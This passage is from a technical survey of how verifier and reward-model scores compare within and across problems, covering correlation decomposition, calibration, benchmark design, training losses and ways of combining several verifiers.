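The verifier that gives every candidate 0.5 is calibrated overall but useless for selection. The one in the first row is calibrated even when problems are split by difficulty and is an excellent filter, but for best-of-10 it is no better than a random choice. The third picks the right answer to both problems, but as a filter it does far worse than chance because its top ten are all candidates for the hard problem. The last selects perfectly both for best-of-10 and as a filter, but its score of 0.2 does not mean a 20 percent chance of being correct.

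### How much agreement lies between problems

Researchers often check a scoring model by correlating its scores with reference labels over a whole data set. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of that correlation helps to choose an answer. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from Llama models. GPT-5, the judge, rated each response from 0 to 100. The reference labels were quality scores between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

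Landesberg writes each score as the average for its problem plus the candidate's deviation from that average, and does the same for the labels. The averages and the deviations then contribute separately to the overall correlation:

overall r = √(B₁ × B₂) × r_between + √(W₁ × W₂) × r_within.

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance between problems for the judge's scores and the labels, and W₁ and W₂ are the corresponding shares within problems. The correlation of the problem averages is r_between, and the correlation of the deviations from those averages is r_within. Differences between problems accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation was 0.47, and the within-problem correlation was 0.27.

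With these figures, the formula shows that agreement within problems contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about problem averages contributes the other 0.41. If the judge had ranked the responses to each problem at random, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

Landesberg measures the effect on selection by recovery, the judge's gain over random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent. The model picked the best of the four responses 31.6 percent of the time, not much above the roughly 25 percent expected from random choice.

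Ties were one cause. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores in 66.5 percent of comparisons. When neither the scores nor the labels tied, it scored the better response higher 67.6 percent of the time. When the judge's ties counted as half correct, accuracy was 55.2 percent. A benchmark that drops ties can therefore make a judge that uses few distinct scores look much more useful than it is.

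GPT-5 could often tell apart responses to which it had given the same score. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. But direct comparison doesn't reliably help. In a 40-prompt pilot with four responses per prompt, recovery was 68.6 percent when all six pairs were compared, lower than the 79.8 percent from scoring each response separately.

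Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-problem correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, recovery is within six percentage points of the within-problem correlation, while the overall correlation is 11 to 23 points higher than recovery. The first result is what a simple model predicts, since expected recovery is exactly ρ if quality and score both follow normal distributions, with correlation ρ within each problem and no ties. The within-problem correlation was clearly the better guide to selection here, though five judges are too few to establish a rule.

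The choice of candidate responses also affects these measures. The data set includes a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Adding it to the main experiment raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, even though GPT-5 had become no better at separating the original four. A test set with obviously bad responses will overstate how well a verifier chooses among several good ones.

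With correctness labels, agreement about problem averages inflated the overall correlation less. On 512 problems from the MATH competition set, with 32 candidates each, only 30 percent of the label variance was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30 percent. An overall correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how much the problems differ in difficulty.

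These judges rate answers on request and did not learn their scores from a pairwise loss, so the numbers don't carry over to verifiers trained on pairs, though the decomposition applies to any scorer. Landesberg also tested whether better calibration would improve selection, by fitting an increasing function from each judge's scores to the labels. The overall correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points. An increasing function can't reverse the order of two candidates or separate two with the same score, so it can affect selection only by creating new ties.

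### When the problem alone predicts the label

A trained verifier can get a high pooled AUROC partly by recognising which problems are easy, like the verifier that gave every answer to the easy problem the same score. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. They trained a verifier pointwise to judge whether a logical formula is equivalent to a reference translation of a problem stated in words, then tested it on 950 candidate formulas for 197 problems.

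Singh and colleagues tested the verifier by giving it only the problem, without the candidate. All candidates for a problem then get the same score, so within-problem AUROC must be 0.5. Pooled AUROC was still 0.751, compared with 0.932 when the verifier saw both. They explain that this happens because candidates for the same problem tend to be similar in quality.

A second version, trained further on correct formulas with one error deliberately added, scored 0.521 from the problem alone and 0.960 with the full input. This training probably removed the shortcut because the corrupted formulas answer the same problems as correct ones. The two versions had almost the same pooled AUROC on the main test, 0.956 and 0.961, so comparing those figures alone would not have shown the difference.

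The same two versions show that the verifier with the higher pooled AUROC can be the worse calibrated one. The second version had the higher AUROC but also the higher calibration error, 0.069 compared with 0.050. The paper's text calls the second version the best calibrated, but its table contradicts this.

Its gains in selection were modest. In sets of eight candidates that included both right and wrong outcomes, the second version chose a right one 63.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for random choice. This comparison doesn't cleanly measure the gap between pooled AUROC and selection, because "right" here meant that the formula led to the correct outcome, while the verifier had learned to predict whether the formula was equivalent to the reference.

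### What reward-model benchmarks test

The best-known benchmarks for reward models test ranking within a problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a model succeeds if it scores the correct response highest. Random choice would succeed 25 percent of the time.

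The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and if the margin between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This tests the size of score gaps as well as the order of answers, but only within one prompt, so adding the same offset to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the result.

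RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 candidates on seven other benchmarks, and the average result correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less well. Among 17 reward models used for training, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good language models, provided that the reward model and the language model shared a lineage and similar training prompts. When they didn't, results dropped sharply, even for reward models with top scores.

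*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) builds similar tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task in the extended versions has five solutions that pass different fractions of the test cases, including one that passes them all. A verifier is scored on whether it puts the best solution first and the worst last, and on how closely its full ranking matches the true one.

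They also report the mean absolute error between a verifier's score and the fraction of tests passed, which looks like a measure of the score's level. But they first rescale each reward model's scores using the highest and lowest score for the task. If this is the usual rescaling from 0 to 1, it is

rescaled score = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

This removes both the offset and any difference in spread between tasks. The top solution gets 1 and the bottom one gets 0, however good or bad they are. That does little harm when a fully correct solution is always present, but on a task with five broken programs, the top one would still get 1.

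Within-problem ranking includes both finding the best answer and identifying the worst, and a verifier that is better at one can be much worse at the other. On MBPP, Nemotron4-340B-Reward put the best solution first on 75.1 percent of tasks, compared with 68.5 percent for test cases written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it would be the better choice for best-of-N. But it put the worst solution last on only 46.0 percent of tasks, compared with 73.9 percent for the generated tests, so it would be a much worse choice for discarding the worst program.

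Adding a different random number to each problem's scores would leave a reward model's result on either benchmark unchanged. A high result therefore supports using the model to choose among answers to one problem similar to those in the benchmark, but not to filter a pool of answers to different problems, accept every answer above a fixed score, or read the score as a probability. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2. That result would have been the same without the constant shift that Demir and colleagues found between its scores for prompts about white and black people.

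Neither benchmark tests whether a verifier can detect that every candidate is wrong. Each prompt or task comes with at least one correct answer, and a verifier that ranks a correct answer first gets full marks even if it would give a higher score to a wrong answer to another problem.

### Testing a verifier before using a global threshold

A global threshold depends on exactly what these benchmarks leave out, so the developer has to test it on data from the intended use.

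1. Collect problems like those the system will face, sample N candidates to each from the generator it will use, and label them all. Keep the problems with no correct candidate and those with no incorrect one. Compare the problem texts with the verifier's training data, because separate identifiers don't guarantee separate problems. Singh and colleagues found that 298 of their 950 test candidates answered problems whose text also appeared in training. On the rest, AUROC was 0.955 instead of 0.961.

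2. Split the data by problem, so that candidates to the same problem stay together. Choose the threshold on one half, for example the lowest at which 95 percent of accepted answers are correct, and test it on the other.

3. Apply the threshold as the system will. If the system runs best-of-N first, the threshold applies to the highest of N scores, which tends to rise with N even when every candidate is wrong. Suppose each wrong candidate independently has a 2 percent chance of passing. On a problem with no correct candidate, the chance that at least one passes is 15 percent with eight candidates and 48 percent with 32. A threshold chosen on single answers would therefore be too lenient.

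4. Report problems with no correct candidate separately, since within-problem AUROC leaves them out. For these, the key figure is how often the system accepts an answer. For the others, count how often it returns a correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing. A strict threshold can look safe simply because it rejects most correct answers too.

5. Repeat the measurement by subject, problem length and difficulty. If the system accepts 900 answers to easy problems, 99 percent of them correct, and 100 answers to hard problems, 59 percent of them correct, overall accuracy is still 95 percent. Users with hard problems would receive a wrong answer two times in five.

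6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, as both Landesberg and Singh and colleagues do. Candidates to one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 candidates to 50 problems contain much less information than 1,000 candidates to 1,000 problems. Even a perfect result needs enough problems behind it. If the system accepts no answer on 100 problems without a correct candidate, the true rate of false acceptance could still be about 3 percent.

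## Ways to put scores for different problems on one scale

If a verifier fails such a test, the easiest repair is recalibration, which fits a function that converts the verifier's scores into probabilities without changing the verifier. Platt scaling, described earlier for gaps, also works on a single candidate's score s, for which it predicts σ(a × s + b). Isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases. Both methods apply the same function to scores from every problem. This can make the average prediction match the share of correct candidates, but if a wrong answer to one problem outscores a right answer to another, no increasing function can reverse their order.

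### What one function for all scores can repair

The verifier from the previous section ranked candidates perfectly within each problem but scored every candidate on the hard problem above every candidate on the easy one. On the easy problem, nine correct candidates score 0.4 and the incorrect one scores 0.3. On the hard problem, the correct candidate scores 0.9 and nine incorrect ones score 0.8. Matching the labels would require predicting 1 at 0.4 and 0 at 0.8, but isotonic regression can't lower its prediction as the score rises. It therefore merges the two groups and predicts 0.5 for both. It predicts 0 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.9.

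The calibration error is now zero, because half of the 18 candidates with a prediction of 0.5 are correct. But nine right answers to the easy problem have the same prediction as nine wrong answers to the hard one. If ties are broken at random, the top ten candidates in the pool include 5.5 correct answers on average, compared with one before recalibration and five in a random selection of ten.

Platt scaling does worse here. The correct candidates have an average score of 0.45 and the incorrect ones 0.75, so the best-fitting a is negative. A negative a reverses the order of all the scores, including those within each problem, so best-of-10 returns a wrong answer to both problems. If the developer forbids negative values, the best fit is a = 0, which predicts 0.5 for every candidate.

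A function that also takes information about the problem as input can correct the order of answers across problems. The simplest version is σ(a × s + b(x)), where b(x) is a separate constant for each problem. In the earlier example, the verifier's scores were 2.20 too low on an easy problem and 2.20 too high on a hard one, so a b of 2.20 for the easy problem and −2.20 for the hard one restores the true log-odds. Each constant shifts all of a problem's scores together, which can change how they rank against other problems' scores. A single b for all problems cannot do this.

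A new problem comes without labels, so the developer has to predict b(x) from what is known when the verifier is used, such as the problem's text or the agreement among its sampled answers. Agreement can mislead on the hardest problems. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and found that when none was correct, the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. A function that treats agreement as a sign of an easy problem would raise the scores of these wrong answers. Fitting b(x) requires labels that show how answers to different problems compare, whatever inputs it uses.

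### Correctness labels on single candidates

Pointwise training puts this information into the verifier. If a candidate has a chance p of being correct, its expected cross-entropy is lowest when σ(s) = p, by the same calculation that matched σ(d) to the share of labelers who prefer an answer. Cross-entropy therefore fixes the score itself, and with it the level, whereas the pairwise loss fixes only the gap between two scores. For candidates that the network cannot tell apart, p is the share that are correct. Squared error on ratings works the same way, with the average rating in place of p.

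The labels have to reflect how often candidates are really correct, but developers often balance a training set so that it contains as many correct candidates as incorrect ones. Balancing the set as a whole adds roughly the same constant to every score, which one global function can remove, but balancing within each problem removes difficulty from the labels. If a generator solves a problem with probability π, balancing that problem's candidates multiplies their apparent odds of being correct by (1 − π) / π. A candidate with a 95 percent chance of being correct on a problem with π = 0.9 then appears to have a 68 percent chance, and one with a 20 percent chance on a problem with π = 0.1 appears to have a 69 percent chance. The shifted verifier gave the same wrong probabilities in the example of an easy and a hard problem, although this verifier was not trained on pairs.

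Pointwise training may also reduce ranking accuracy somewhat. Li and Zhu trained their hidden-state verifier on the same candidates from Qwen3-1.7B with each of three losses: the pairwise loss, cross-entropy, and ListMLE, which fits the Plackett-Luce model to a complete ranking of a problem's candidates. The table gives averages and standard deviations over training runs.

| Data set | Loss | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
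|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pairwise | 85.93 ± 0.56% | 0.718 ± 0.007 |
| GSM8K | ListMLE | 84.59 ± 1.41% | 0.694 ± 0.027 |
| GSM8K | Cross-entropy | 83.91 ± 0.45% | 0.687 ± 0.006 |
| MATH-500 | Pairwise | 66.91 ± 0.89% | 0.620 ± 0.014 |
| MATH-500 | ListMLE | 66.69 ± 1.40% | 0.614 ± 0.016 |
| MATH-500 | Cross-entropy | 66.57 ± 2.15% | 0.587 ± 0.017 |

On GSM8K, the pairwise loss beat cross-entropy by 2 percentage points, well outside the variation between runs. On MATH-500, the accuracies were too close to separate, but the pairwise loss had the higher AUROC. The pairwise loss may do better because a network trained with cross-entropy can lower its loss by recognising easy problems, which doesn't help it rank answers, and this network has only about 2 million parameters for both tasks. Correctness labels don't order the correct candidates among themselves, so ListMLE enforces an arbitrary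 order on them. ListMLE also doesn't determine the overall level of each problem's scores, because adding the same constant to all of them has no effect in the Plackett-Luce model.

Li and Zhu measured only selection and ranking within problems. Their comparison therefore shows how much worse cross-entropy does in a best-of-8 system, but not how much it helps when a developer filters a pool of answers to different problems.

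### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Ranking accuracy may drop less for larger models. Earlier comparisons of the two kinds of training usually couldn't separate the effect of the loss function from differences in the data, because ratings and preferences came from different collections. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each problem's two responses from 0 to 4, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training preference models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

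| Training | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin inside the loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with each pair's loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7% |
| The same weighted loss, starting from the model trained on ratings | 93.7% |

The model trained on ratings ranked about as well on average as the best model trained on preferences alone, but the results varied by category. On reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, plain Bradley-Terry training scored 97.9 percent and training on ratings scored 95.8. On difficult chat questions, training on ratings led by 84.2 to 80.3. The averages suggest that a large model can learn levels without ranking worse overall, while the reasoning scores are consistent with Li and Zhu's result.

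Combining the two kinds of label worked best, probably because each records something the other misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Ratings distinguish a pair of excellent responses from a pair of poor ones. The preference task had one label of that sort, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless, but Wang and colleagues excluded those annotations because a pairwise loss cannot use them.

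The order of training affects whether scores stay on a common scale. The model trained on ratings typically gave scores between 0 and 4. The final model started from that model, then went through Bradley-Terry training and a step that extrapolated the resulting change in weights. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. The range alone doesn't prove that comparisons across problems became worse, but nothing in the later training constrained the scores to the original scale. A developer could keep a pointwise term in the loss throughout, or train on ratings last.

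Wang and colleagues recommend models trained on ratings for filtering by an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models only for choosing among responses to the same prompt. The limit on Bradley-Terry models is a little too strict, since the released pairwise models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests selected from a pool much better than chance. The recommendation of rating models also needs checking. Wang and colleagues call the rating model well calibrated because its scores stay in the range of the ratings and each value has a meaning. Staying in range doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a model that gave every response a 2 would also do so.

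### A verifier that reads pairs but learns from single labels

Showing a verifier two candidates at once doesn't make its scores relative. The verifier in *Calibrated Reasoning* reads a problem with two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning, and rates each answer from 0 to 10. Garg and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether each answer is correct. They first convert a rating v into a probability,

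p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08 × v,

and then reward the model with the negative cross-entropy between p̂ and the correctness label, added up over the two answers. Two wrong answers earn the highest reward when both ratings are 0.

The conversion keeps p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9 to prevent extreme penalties for confident mistakes. The expected reward is highest when p̂ equals the true chance p that the answer is correct, so the best rating is (p − 0.1) / 0.08. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct should get 2.5, one with an 80 percent chance should get 8.75, and any answer with a chance above 90 percent should get 10. A developer who needs a probability should therefore use p̂ rather than v / 10.

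Before training, Qwen3-8B gave nearly every answer a 10, and only about half of those answers were correct. After training, the ratings spread over the scale, and the share of correct answers at each rating was much closer to perfect calibration. Garg and colleagues show this in a plot but don't report a calibration error, so the result is hard to compare with those of other verifiers. When training moved on to harder material that included code, the ratings became less informative and bunched around 5, the best rating for an answer that the model cannot judge. Garg and colleagues responded by allowing longer reasoning, rewarding more varied output and removing the hardest problems.

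The system generates two answers and uses the verifier's ratings to decide whether to stop, generating more only if both are rated incorrect. With Qwen3-32B answering the 2025 AIME problems, this method reached 77 percent accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that majority voting used. A candidate's rating may still depend on the answer shown beside it, which is a weakness for pooled selection. Averaging the candidate's ratings from pairings with several other answers would reduce that effect but require more calls to the verifier.

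### Comparisons between candidates to different problems

A developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry loss and add pairs that compare answers to different problems. Each such pair adds an edge between two problems in the comparison graph. If each problem's own candidate answers are already connected, Li and Zhu's 500 GSM8K problems would need at least 499 of these edges to form one connected graph. The scores would then have one free constant instead of 500. One noisy comparison per link would give poor estimates, so in practice the developer needs many more, with wins in both directions.

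In the earlier example, such a pair exposes a wrong offset. The easy problem's best candidate has a 95 percent chance of being correct, and the hard problem's best has 20 percent. When exactly one is correct, it is the easy problem's candidate 98.7 percent of the time. The verifier with the right log-odds predicts this figure, and its expected loss on the pair is about 0.07. The verifier with shifted scores predicts 48.4 percent, and its expected loss is about 0.72.

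Existing correctness labels already supply these pairs. Any correct candidate can be the winner over any incorrect candidate from another problem. The difficulty term a(x), which cancels within a problem, now stays in the prediction:

P(candidate 1 is the correct one) = σ([s₁ + a(x₁)] − [s₂ + a(x₂)]).

When pairs include answers to different problems, the best-fitting score is the full log-odds of being correct, plus one constant for the whole data set. Platt scaling can estimate that constant. Problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect also become useful again, because they supply winners or losers for pairs with other problems. As with cross-entropy, a developer who balances correct and incorrect candidates within each problem before drawing pairs would lose the information about difficulty.

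When preferences have no correct answer to check against, someone has to judge the new pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the theory doesn't require both responses to share a prompt, and that using different prompts can make the labels more accurate. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. Suppose quality within each problem is normally distributed with variance 1, and an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability σ(difference in quality). Then about 67.5 percent of labels on random pairs from one problem are correct. If the problems' average quality also varies with variance 1, pairs from different problems differ more on average, and about 72.5 percent of their labels are correct.

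Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 40,000 labelled pairs for each of two data sets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They generated the responses with three Gemma and Llama models, each with and without extra fine-tuning. A released reward model, which they call the golden reward model, labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, with random errors at a controlled rate. They trained small verifiers on pairs from the same prompt or from random prompts, then measured how much best-of-N selection with each verifier raised the golden reward model's score. Verifiers trained on pairs from random prompts raised it more.

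Pairs from different prompts helped mostly because their responses differed more in quality. When Sun and colleagues built same-prompt pairs from the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training often failed to produce a useful verifier, and using pairs from different prompts helped a great deal. When they instead paired the best of the ten with the worst, using different prompts brought little or no gain. Random pairs from one prompt differed in quality about as little as the middle-ranked pairs.

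Best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, so these experiments show better ranking within problems but do not test whether scores are comparable across problems. The simulated annotator is also a problem, because it compared responses to different prompts by the golden reward model's scores and so assumed that those scores were correct across prompts. If the golden model learned from same-prompt pairs, its score levels for different prompts are as unconstrained as any other pairwise verifier's, and the new verifier would copy them.

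Human annotators might not agree on what it means to compare answers to different prompts. It is easy to say which is correct when one answer is a correct sum and the other is a wrong proof. It is much less clear whether a good recipe is more helpful than a partly successful explanation of a tax rule. One annotator might judge how well each answer serves its reader, and another how well it does given the difficulty of the question. These standards produce different score levels across prompts, and the second deliberately adjusts for difficulty. Even for two responses to the same prompt, raw agreement between annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before paying for many comparisons across prompts, a developer should have several people judge the same sample and check that they agree.

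Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on winners and losers as separate examples, labeling each winner 1 and each loser 0. It was more robust than Bradley-Terry training when annotators made many errors, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. If both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the classifier learns nothing about how good a prompt's responses are overall, like Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's model trained on win or loss. If the pairs are drawn at random across prompts, a response's label records whether it beat a response from anywhere in the data, so good responses win more often even when all the responses to their own prompt are good.

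### Quality grades and user satisfaction

Grading each response on its own, for example as "good" or "bad", avoids these unusual comparisons and helps determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. These grades are easy to confuse with graded preferences, such as those in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024). Graded preferences give the strength of a preference between two responses to one prompt, which leaves that level undetermined.

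*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds such grades to preference pairs. Its verifier gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher score. With preferences alone, training pushes the winner towards 9 and the loser towards 1, even if both are good. The method therefore assigns scores 1 to 3 to bad responses, 4 to 6 to normal ones and 7 to 9 to good ones. For two good responses, the objective counts only scores from 7 to 9, so the loser can score below the winner and still be rated good.

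On RewardBench, the grades cut the calibration error of a 32-billion-parameter verifier from 10.62 to 5.18 percent. They also moved the scores of 100 responses that experts had picked as good towards 7 to 9, and the scores of 100 picked as bad towards 1 to 3. These were clear cases, so the test is weak evidence about responses near a threshold. Ranking accuracy fell from 91.3 to 88.9 percent on RewardBench but rose from 66.1 to 67.3 percent on a benchmark of objectively correct answers. The paper attributes this mixed result to noise in its grades, which an AI model assigned and people corrected only lightly. The method can train on graded and ungraded pairs together.

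*WildReward* takes its grades from users' replies in recorded chatbot conversations, which sometimes show whether the previous response was good. A language model sorted these replies into explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, with a neutral class for everything else. Dropping the neutral cases left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

The verifier answers three yes-or-no questions about each response, namely whether its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training applies cross-entropy to each answer, and the score is

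score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give an expected label of 2.7, which is the score. The calculation uses only one response, so an offset would change the loss. The method also doesn't assume that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction.

As evidence that its verifier's scores are comparable across queries, *WildReward* reports a test on many different conversations. The verifier predicted whether users received responses well or badly, with a significantly higher AUROC than conventional reward models. The test is relevant, but it favours a verifier trained on the same kind of label. A verifier can also achieve a high pooled AUROC partly by recognising which requests tend to leave users dissatisfied, whatever the response. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's pool of rated responses,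 the *WildReward* verifier selected responses no better than other reward models did.

User satisfaction can also differ systematically from quality. Users often react badly when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and an automatic check corrected 572 labels that reflected such reactions, about 0.3 percent of the data. Without that check, the 4-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy at preferring correct refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent, because it had learned to score refusals low in general. These tests compared responses to the same prompt, but the same labels also determine how high scores are from one prompt to another. If users complain more about one kind of request, a verifier trained on their reactions will give lower scores to responses to those requests, even when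 they are as good as any others. Neutral messages could hide such differences too, since about 82 percent of follow-up messages in a sample of 10,000 expressed no feedback, and the score level therefore reflects the minority of users who reacted.

### Predicting a problem's average score

The remaining approach estimates each problem's level from its text. Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 4,000 prompts, split equally among coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from each of five language models and averaged the scores a reward model gave them. A linear model predicted this average from the prompt's embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents its text. For one reward model, the linear model explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Within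 mathematics it explained only 19 to 34 percent, so part of the overall figure comes from differences between categories.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons for this regularity in reward models trained on pairs, and they call both speculation. Preference data usually has many prompts with few responses each, which may push a network towards one scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose their comparisons on almost every prompt and so give the prompts a common reference point.

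A predictable average is not a measure of difficulty, because it mixes two quantities:

average score = problem offset + average quality of the responses.

Suppose one problem has an offset of 2 and an average quality of 1, while another has an offset of 0 and an average quality of 3. Both average scores are 3, but the generator does much worse on the first problem. A response of quality 3 scores 5 on the first problem and 3 on the second. Subtracting the predicted average gives 2 and 0, so two equally good responses still get different scores. The subtraction removes the offset, but it also removes the difference in average quality. Predicting the average accurately doesn't solve this, because an offset can be easy to predict and still be unrelated to difficulty, as it would be if it were 5 on every geometry problem and −5 on every algebra problem.

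Routing works despite this ambiguity because the offset cancels when a router compares language models on the same problem. Hasanaliyev and colleagues report that their router beat one that always picks the model with the best average in a prompt's category. Their rule also subtracts a penalty for each model's cost, so it relies on the size of the score differences. If the same difference means a large improvement on one problem and a tiny one on another, the router will pay for the expensive model on problems where it helps little.

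A developer can estimate difficulty itself by keeping the same set-up and replacing the reward with a correctness label. The linear model then predicts how often the generator solves a problem, and the log-odds of that prediction can be an input to b(x) in the recalibration function. With 32 labelled answers per training problem, the typical sampling error in each measured success rate is at most 9 percentage points. The estimate applies to only one generator, because a problem that one model solves nine times in ten may be too hard for another. The developer therefore has to refit b(x) when the generator changes.

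## Combining verifiers by their rankings within a problem

A system that only chooses among candidates for one problem doesn't need scores that are comparable across problems. But if it uses several verifiers, it has to combine their scores, and each verifier has its own offset and unit. The simplest rule is to add the scores and return the candidate with the highest total. In this example, three verifiers score four candidates for the same problem.

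| Candidate | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11.7 | 0.8 |
| C | −5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −3.9 | −5 |
| D | −20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −19.7 | −20 |

Verifiers 2 and 3 both rank B first, and verifier 1 ranks it second. A still has the highest total score, because verifier 1 scores A above B by 20, while the other two together score B above A by only 1.4. Giving verifier 1 this much influence would be right if its larger gaps reflected that much more confidence, but training time and penalties can also make one verifier's gaps larger than another's.

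Offsets play no part in this failure. If verifier v adds an offset c_v(x) to all its scores for problem x, the total for candidate y becomes

Σ [s_v(x, y) + c_v(x)] = Σ s_v(x, y) + Σ c_v(x), summed over the verifiers v.

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change the winner. For example, subtracting 20 from all of verifier 1's scores lowers every total by 20, and A still wins. Dividing those scores by 20 instead changes their unit, so the totals become 1.8 for A and 2.2 for B, and B wins.

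### When offsets do matter

Offsets can change the winner under other rules. A cautious developer might rank candidates by their minimum score over the verifiers, so that a candidate needs a good score from all of them. In the example, B wins under this rule. Subtracting 20 from verifier 1's scores lowers B's minimum to −10 but leaves A's at 0.1, so A wins, even though no verifier's ranking has changed. B also wins by median score at first, but adding 20 to verifier 2's scores raises A's median to 20.1 and B's to 10, so A wins.

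Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the median and minimum "meaningless" when reward models have different offsets. Their remedy is a small penalty on (s₊ + s₋)² during training, where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the better and worse candidates in a pair. Like Montgomery and colleagues' penalty on squared scores, it centres scores on zero, but theirs also shrinks the gap, because

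s₊² + s₋² = ½(s₊ + s₋)² + ½(s₊ − s₋)².

For the minimum and median, it is enough that all the verifiers follow the same convention. With the penalty in place, Eisenstein and colleagues compared several rules for combining five reward models in best-of-N. The differences were small, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. The minimum did slightly better for smaller models on a summarisation task but worse overall, so the cautious choice of taking the minimum brought little benefit even when the verifiers had been trained to share a convention.

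An offset can also change which candidates pass a global cut-off on the combined score. Candidate B's total of 11.7 passes a cut-off of zero, but subtracting 20 from verifier 1's scores lowers the total to −8.3, which fails.

Offsets can also distort the weights in a weighted sum if a developer fits them on scores pooled across problems. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 among a problem's candidates and the same average on every problem. Verifier 1's score is the quality plus an offset with a variance of 4 across problems, so it ranks each problem's candidates perfectly. Verifier 2 has no offset, but its score is the quality plus independent noise with a variance of 1 for each candidate. A least-squares fit on the pooled data gives verifier 1 a weight of 1/9 and verifier 2 a weight of 4/9, and within a problem the weighted sum has a correlation of only 0.78 with quality. Subtracting each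 verifier's average score for the problem before fitting gives weights of 1 and 0. The developer can also fit the weights on differences between candidates for the same problem, because the offsets cancel.

### Subtracting a reference score

Developers often can't retrain the verifiers they want to combine, but they can subtract a reference score for each problem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this before combining a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. They transform each score s into

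u = log σ(s − s_ref),

where s_ref is the same reward model's score for a reference response to the same prompt, and then add up the u values. An offset raises s and s_ref equally, so it cancels. Without the reference, it would not. In the three-verifier example, adding up log σ(s) picks B, but subtracting 20 from verifier 1's scores first makes A the winner, as it did for the minimum.

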